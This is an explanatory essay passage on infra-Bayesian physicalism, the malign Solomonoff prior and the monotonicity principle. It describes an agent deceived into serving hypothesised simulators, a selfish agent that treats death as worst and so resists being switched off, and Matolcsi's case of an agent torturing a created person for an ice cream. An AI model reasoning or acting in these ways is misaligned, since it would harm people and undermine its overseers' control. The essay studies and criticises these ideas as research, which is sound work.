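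Wyeth changed his mind after discussions with other researchers, including Kosoy, Demski and Eisenstat. An agent that uses the Solomonoff prior does not expect to be running on a computer. For all it knows, its observations might have come from the inside of a star, so it is surprised that they come from a robot's sensors and looks for a hypothesis that would explain this. But anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, and should not be surprised to be the kind of object that makes predictions. Wyeth compares the agent to a dualist who reasons that, since he might have been a rock, a mind who takes a personal interest in minds must have created him. Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice.

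Kosoy also blames the missing bridge, but she thinks the danger extends beyond the Solomonoff prior. In a review below Xu's essay, she imagines seven wizards who summon a being of great intelligence to save their world. The being soon understands the world's laws, which are simple and give no hint of a simulation, but it cannot explain why it is itself and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. Then it realizes that many civilizations in other universes would have a motive to simulate exactly its point of view. It concludes that they are its real summoners and sets out to please them. Kosoy argues that this reasoning requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own acts and observations, and enough intelligence to think about other universes. Since a powerful agent can hardly do without the first or the last, she thinks a robust defence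 must change the hypotheses.

One reader replied that no argument about distant universes would persuade him to stab his family. Kosoy asked him to suppose he was highly confident that the simulators would send his family to heaven if he did and to hell if he didn't. The reader said he couldn't imagine being more than 95 per cent confident of any such argument, because he would always doubt whether it was the right way to think. A Cartesian agent may not share this sensible attitude. If the program that includes the simulators is 50 bits shorter than the one that doesn't, the agent's prior favours it by a factor of 2^50, which is too large for ordinary caution to offset.

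The two views are each right about part of the argument. The simulators' programs may gain weight because simulations of a planet occupy more places than the planet itself. If so, any reasoner has reason to wonder whether it is in a simulation, although this depends on speculation about what other civilizations would do. The other source of weight, the discount on the address, shows a defect in the prior. The discount exists only because the honest program needs extra bits to exclude stars and dust. If it accounts for all 50 bits, the simulators would lose their whole advantage under a prior that took for granted that the agent was a reasoner of some kind.

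These results also depend on the choice of machine, which counts against treating them as discoveries. An agent's location doesn't depend on the language used to describe the universe. If changing the language moves the agent's near-certainty from being Ann to being Ben, or from being on the real planet to being in a simulation, its credence reflects the language more than its location.

Kosoy instead removes the agent's point of view from its hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes a universe from outside, without specifying the agent's location. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in that universe where the code is running. It should expect to see the inputs the code receives there.

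## A physicalist theory in which nothing counts as bad

An agent that looks for its own source code in a universe needs a way to tell whether the universe is running that code. Kosoy and Appel propose one in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021). Their theory removes the boundary between agent and world, and with it the long bridge hypotheses that gave the simulators much of their advantage. But an agent can use their test to establish only that a program is running, not that it isn't. As a result, the agent can't prefer that any program not run, even one that simulates somebody in agony.

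### How to tell what a universe computes

A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about physics and computation. It concerns pairs (y, x), where y assigns an output to every program the agent might consider and x is a complete history of the physical world. Each hypothesis may describe physical histories in its own terms, such as particles, fields or the cells of the Game of Life. The belief is a credal set because an agent with limited computing power doesn't know what most programs output.

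Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. According to one hypothesis, a computer will print the output on a sheet of paper, so the possible pairs of output and paper state are (0, "the paper shows 0") and (1, "the paper shows 1"). According to another, the paper will stay blank whatever the output is, so the possible pairs are (0, "blank") and (1, "blank").

Kosoy explained the test to Filan as a comparison between two imagined cases, one in which the program outputs 0 and one in which it outputs 1. If the physical world would look different between them, the universe is running the program.

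The *bridge transform* makes this precise by adding a set α, which contains the assignments of outputs that the physical history leaves open. In cases without probabilities, a triple (y, α, x) is possible if and only if

$$y \in \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad (y', x) \text{ is possible under the hypothesis for every } y' \in \alpha$$

If the paper shows 1, α cannot contain 0, since the pair (0, "the paper shows 1") is impossible. So α is {1}, which means the program is running. If the paper is blank, α can be {0, 1}. The physical history is then compatible with either output, which means the program isn't running.

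Sometimes the physical world depends only partly on a program's output. Suppose a lamp will light with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program isn't running is then at most 1 minus the difference between these two probabilities, or 0.4.

The agent applies the test to its own source code, which takes a history of acts and observations as input and outputs the next act. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent imagines its code responding to a red room by raising its left hand, and then by raising its right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, then under that hypothesis the universe is running the code with a red room as input. The towel over the camera is no longer a problem, because the agent's hypotheses describe the physical world rather than the camera's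 pixels.

To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which its code acts as the policy prescribes. Kosoy and Appel make an exception for false memories. If somebody runs the code with a record of events that the code never went through, the agent treats the code's response as outside its control. Without this exception, the agent could never trust its memory and so could never learn.

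The test works only with credal sets. A Bayesian who is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 has no other output to compare, so the universe would always count as running 2 + 2. Kosoy says that for Bayesian hypotheses, more or less every program would always count as running.

Even with credal sets, what counts as running depends partly on what the agent takes for granted. If a hypothesis includes some mathematical fact, that fact is physically realized in every history the hypothesis allows. Kosoy and Appel ask whether this makes the test subjective. They suggest that it may not, because an agent that has learned the fact is part of the universe, so the fact has left a physical trace that other agents should recognize. They have no theorem to support this.

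### Preferences about programs

Each hypothesis may describe the physical world in its own terms, so an agent can't define its goals in the terms of just one. To want paperclips, it would need a rule for recognizing paperclips among quantum fields, and that rule would be another bridge hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel instead define the agent's preferences over which programs the universe runs and what those programs output. An agent that wants paperclips starts from some theory of physics in which it can define them, and wants the universe to run that theory's calculations for a world with many paperclips.

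This commits the agent to valuing a simulation of something as much as the thing itself. Filan imagined a quantum universe in which a computer simulates a classical world, and a classical universe in which a computer simulates a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that a physicalist agent's preferences can't really distinguish between the two universes. She said some people may object to this, while others may be glad to stop worrying about whether they live in a simulation.

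The agent also can't care how many times the universe runs a program on the same input. Kosoy's reason is that nobody can say in general where one copy ends and another begins. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is less clear how many copies run on two servers side by side, on a single computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, or on a computer with thicker wires.

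For a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, Kosoy and Appel propose a rule that we can write as

$$U_{\text{phys}} = \max_{h} \; \min_{d \text{ extends } h} U(d)$$

Here h is any history that the agent actually experiences, d is a complete life beginning with h, and U(d) is that life's value. (Kosoy and Appel use losses instead of utilities, so their formula swaps the maximum and minimum.) Suppose one copy of the agent has a life worth 7 and another has a life worth 2. The agent's utility is 7, and adding a copy whose life is worth −50 would not change it. If instead there is only one copy, and it dies after a childhood that could have led to a life worth anything from −20 to 9, the agent's utility is −20.

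A selfish agent of this kind therefore treats death as the worst way its life could have continued, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off. It can also count a simulated experience as its own. If Omega ran the agent's code on the experience of opening a box with $1 million inside, the agent could value that as much as opening a real one. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artefact and expect less selfish preferences to avoid it.

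### The monotonicity principle in two rooms

The bridge transform treats running and not running differently. When the paper is blank, α can be {0, 1}, but {0} and {1} also pass the test, because a smaller set has fewer members to check. So the program may still be running in a part of the world the hypothesis does not describe.

Kosoy and Appel allow this because they want a more detailed description of the world to narrow the agent's uncertainty without contradicting what the agent already believed. We can describe the world in terms of tennis balls, bacteria or quantum fields, and a more detailed description may reveal calculations that a coarser one leaves out. A coarse description therefore can't rule out any program. As Kosoy told Filan, for all a physicalist agent knows, something smaller than quantum fields might encode large numbers of suffering people.

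Her simplest example is an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Each experience corresponds to a program, which is the agent's code with that room as its input. Suppose red is worth 1 to the agent, green is worth −10, and the value of having both experiences is the sum of the two. The agent can make sure it experiences a given room, but it can never be sure that it doesn't.

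| Rooms the agent is certain to experience | Value if it experiences only those | What it may experience | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | neither, red, green or both | −10 |
| Red | 1 | red or both | −9 |
| Green | −10 | green or both | −10 |
| Both | −9 | both | −9 |

The agent chooses by the worst case, so its dislike of the green room doesn't affect its choices. It is indifferent between experiencing the green room and experiencing nothing. It would also rather experience both rooms than neither, even though it values both at −9 and neither at 0.

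The same thing happens whatever values we start with. Making another room certain only removes possibilities, so the worst case never gets worse. Under the *monotonicity principle*, it can never count as worse for a program to run than not to run. Kosoy and Appel prove that replacing the agent's original values with the worst-case values leaves its evaluations unchanged, so they may as well require preferences to obey the principle from the start.

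The agent can strongly prefer a universe that runs a happy life to one that runs a miserable life instead. But it ranks the destruction of everything it cares about as the worst outcome, and it can never regard creating an extra, separate world as a loss, however terrible that world is.

### The tortured person and the ice cream

David Matolcsi argues that infra-Bayesianism leads to the same conclusion even without the bridge transform, given a plausible assumption about ethics. In his example, an agent can create a new person and torture him for a hundred years, and if it does, a child will get an ice cream. He reasons roughly as follows.

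1. An infra-Bayesian agent acts as if everything it has no information about is as bad as possible. For all it knows, the insides of quarks contain vast numbers of people suffering in every possible way.
2. These people include exact copies of the person the agent could create, undergoing exactly the same torture.
3. The badness of torturing exact copies of a person grows less than proportionally with the number of copies.
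4. Torturing one more copy therefore adds almost nothing to the badness the agent already assumes.
5. An ice cream is good, so the worst case contains no hidden copies of this child eating this ice cream. The ice cream keeps its full value.
6. The agent creates the person and tortures him.

Matolcsi supports the third premise by considering simulated torture. To him, running the same simulation on two computers doesn't seem twice as bad as running it on one, and a computer that double-checks every step already runs it twice in a sense. He has the same intuition about flesh-and-blood clones with identical memories and thoughts.

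For example, suppose that torturing n copies has a badness of 1,000,000 × √n and the ice cream is worth 1. The first victim adds 1,000,000 to the badness. When there are already n victims, another adds about 500,000/√n, which is less than 1 if n is above 250 billion.

The third premise has to mean that the badness of one more copy shrinks towards zero as copies are added, and not just that total badness grows less than proportionally. If the first victim counted for 1,000,000 and every later one for 500,000, total badness would grow less than proportionally, but no number of hidden victims would make the ice cream worth the torture.

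A Bayesian who believes in a huge universe doesn't face the same problem. She may think it contains many hidden victims, but she has no reason to expect more hidden cases of torture than of people eating ice cream. If there are equally many of each and both follow the square-root rule, one more torture is still a million times as bad as one more ice cream is good.

Matolcsi's argument depends on what the agent cannot observe, so he does not claim that infra-Bayesian agents would be destructive in general. One reader thought that an agent that always assumes the worst would see all kinds of horrors as improvements. Matolcsi replied that the agent would soon notice that the chair in front of it isn't broken, and would then have no reason to break it.

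### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy answered that the conclusion follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows for anything to be simulated somewhere. Her physicalist theory assumes this because of how it treats more detailed descriptions, but infra-Bayesianism in general does not. She conjectures that the assumption is important for learning, though nobody knows whether it is necessary.

An infra-Bayesian agent averages the worst cases of its hypotheses, weighted by a prior, which greatly limits the wider argument. Suppose it gives a weight of w to a hypothesis that excludes hidden people, and the rest to a hypothesis that allows quarks to contain anything. The torture counts in full only under the first hypothesis, so creating the victim is worth about 1 − 1,000,000w. The agent therefore refuses to create the victim if w is above one in a million, even though it may never be able to confirm that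 there are no hidden people. A physicalist agent has no such protection, because the bridge transform allows for hidden programs under every hypothesis.

Kosoy has also suggested that an AI that follows the principle might do little harm, because it could use the same resources to create happiness instead of suffering. Kosoy and Appel consider an AI that learns its user's preferences and adapts them to fit the principle. They argue that in all probable cases the results would be close to the best for the user, although they want a more careful analysis.

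One exception is an AI that has to choose between destroying everything and creating a future that is even worse. Kosoy and Appel think that something must already have gone terribly wrong if those are the only options. Another exception is an AI that creates several separate worlds, some of them bad. Kosoy and Appel usually see no incentive for an AI to do this, but one that serves several people might do it as a compromise. If it makes one world for Alice and another for Bob, Alice's world may contain what Bob regards as atrocities.

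Matolcsi strongly opposes this way of accepting the principle. The appeal to opportunity cost also doesn't cover his example, because the suffering there is a means to something good and doesn't compete with it for resources. A physicalist agent would buy the ice cream without torturing anyone if that took fewer resources, but only to save resources.

Kosoy also mentions "transcartesian" agents as a possible way to avoid the principle. A transcartesian agent regards itself as an ordinary part of the universe but treats some other agent, such as its human user, as privileged. Its preferences can then concern what the user does and observes, not just which programs run, so it can regard some of the user's experiences as worse than nothing. But the agent needs a bridge hypothesis to find the user's experiences in the physical world. Simulators were so persuasive because of bridge hypotheses,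 so the agent may be open to the same deception as the user.

Finally, Kosoy stresses that she is proposing research directions, not asking anyone to build a powerful AI on her current philosophical assumptions. She thinks researchers are far from confident enough in any such assumptions to do that. This answers the charge of recklessness well, but Matolcsi's example is also an objection to the theory as an account of rational preference, and that objection applies whether or not anyone builds the agent.

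### Accepting the principle

Kosoy and Appel admit that the principle conflicts with preferences that seem coherent, and arguably with human ones, since people can imagine worlds they would call worse than nothing. In 2021, they thought the most plausible explanation was that humans are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors had no need to be, and people took many centuries to stop regarding human minds as special. This may be right about human psychology, but a person who fully accepts that she is a physical creature can still think a world of torture is worse than no world, without making any obvious mistake about physics.

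They also suggest that an apparent preference for death may really be a belief about what follows it. Suppose an agent values true death at −100 and a painful life at −50. If it has a credence of 0.6 that dying will lead to something neutral, worth 0, then dying is worth 0.4 × −100 = −40, and the agent prefers it to the painful life. This reconciles the preference with the principle, but it attributes a belief in some kind of afterlife to people who may sincerely deny believing in one. Kosoy and Appel think similar reasoning applies to agents that aren't selfish, but it is less clear how that reasoning would explain someone's refusal to create a stranger who will be tortured.

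The last possibility they list is to accept the principle and its odd consequences. One reader of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* found this natural, because puzzles about observers and their copies had already led the reader to suspect that what fundamentally matters is how much something exists. The reader suggested that people sometimes prefer not to exist because evolution gave our ancestors intense aversions to suffering, which usually helped them survive but can misfire. Creatures that evolved brains with unlimited computing power, the reader argued, would never prefer non-existence. The reader offered this explanation tentatively, and at most it would show which preferences evolution favours, not which ones a rational agent must have.

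Kosoy remains undecided. In a review about a year after the theory appeared, she called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it, and wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. She still regarded the theory as her best guess about what all sufficiently advanced minds eventually become.

### Counting copies in full

One can resist Matolcsi's argument by rejecting his premise about copies. If every copy counts in full, torturing one more person adds 1,000,000 to the badness however many victims the quarks contain, so the agent refuses.

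The agent then needs to know what counts as a copy, so Kosoy's questions about adjacent servers and thick wires need answers. Her theory would also need rebuilding, because the set α represents whether a program is running but not how many times. If the number of hidden victims has no limit, the worst case is infinitely bad whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to prefer one act to another.

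One commenter on Matolcsi's argument observed that an agent that counts every copy in full would fill the universe with copies of whichever being is best. An agent that discounts copies would create the best lives first and then move on to different ones. Matolcsi prefers the more varied universe.

### Measuring harm from a neutral baseline

Another commenter proposed keeping the discount for copies and changing what the agent assumes about the unknown. Places worse than a lifeless desert are rare, because somebody usually has to work to create them. Meteorites falling at random on a minefield would improve it by destroying some of the mines. Similarly, random guessing on a test with five possible answers per question scores about 20 per cent, and a person needs to know many of the answers to score zero reliably.

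This proposal sets the value of a thoroughly randomized environment at zero. The agent assumes that whatever it does not know about will push the outcome towards zero rather than towards the worst case, so it would have no reason to imagine hidden torture inside quarks. It would count the new person's suffering in full and refuse to create him.

But the agent would lose some of its protection against exploitation. Ingrid declined the bet against Omega because a plan to answer yes was worth −$0.475 in the worst case. If Omega is as helpful as possible, the same plan is worth $0.575. An agent that assumes the result closest to zero would therefore value the plan at $0, the same as declining. It would then have no reason to refuse a bet that Omega may have designed to take its money. The commenter also did not know how the change would affect the theory's proofs.

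### A bridge transform that can say no

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) drops the monotonicity principle by changing the bridge transform. Its "conservative" version starts from the possibilities in which the physical history leaves as much open as possible, and discards those in which extra programs run unseen. If the paper is blank, α has to be {0, 1}, so the agent concludes that the program isn't running. In the two-room example, the worst-case values now match the original ones: 0 for neither, 1 for red, −10 for green and −9 for both. The agent now avoids the green room, and an agent with ordinary human preferences would refuse to torture somebody to get an ice cream.

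Such an agent also has a reason to be careful about what it simulates. To predict how a person would react to something terrible, it could run a detailed simulation of that person, but that simulation might itself be a program the agent doesn't want to run. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that the agent could instead use a rougher method, which narrows down the answer without reproducing the experience. An agent bound by the monotonicity principle would have no reason to do this except to save computing time.

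Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021 and called it a "cheap way to escape monotonicity", because it conflicts with their requirement about more detailed descriptions. Suppose a coarse description mentions only a quiet laboratory, while a finer one includes a chip whose state matches the program's output. Under the original transform, the coarse description leaves open whether the program is running, and the finer one establishes that it is. Under the conservative transform, the agent concludes from the coarse description that the program isn't running, then has to retract that conclusion given the finer one.

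Kosoy and Appel expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn, but they did not prove it. They have since added a note to their list of open problems saying that there seem to be interesting ways to avoid the principle. Like the original, the conservative transform leaves the agent's belief about which programs are running unchanged when applied to it again, provided that belief is already suitable.

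The conservative transform assumes that a program isn't running unless the hypothesis implies that it is, instead of assuming that any program might be running. An agent can guard against overlooking hidden suffering by assigning some prior probability to more detailed hypotheses that include such suffering. The agent's prior then determines how much hidden suffering it allows for, as a Bayesian's does.
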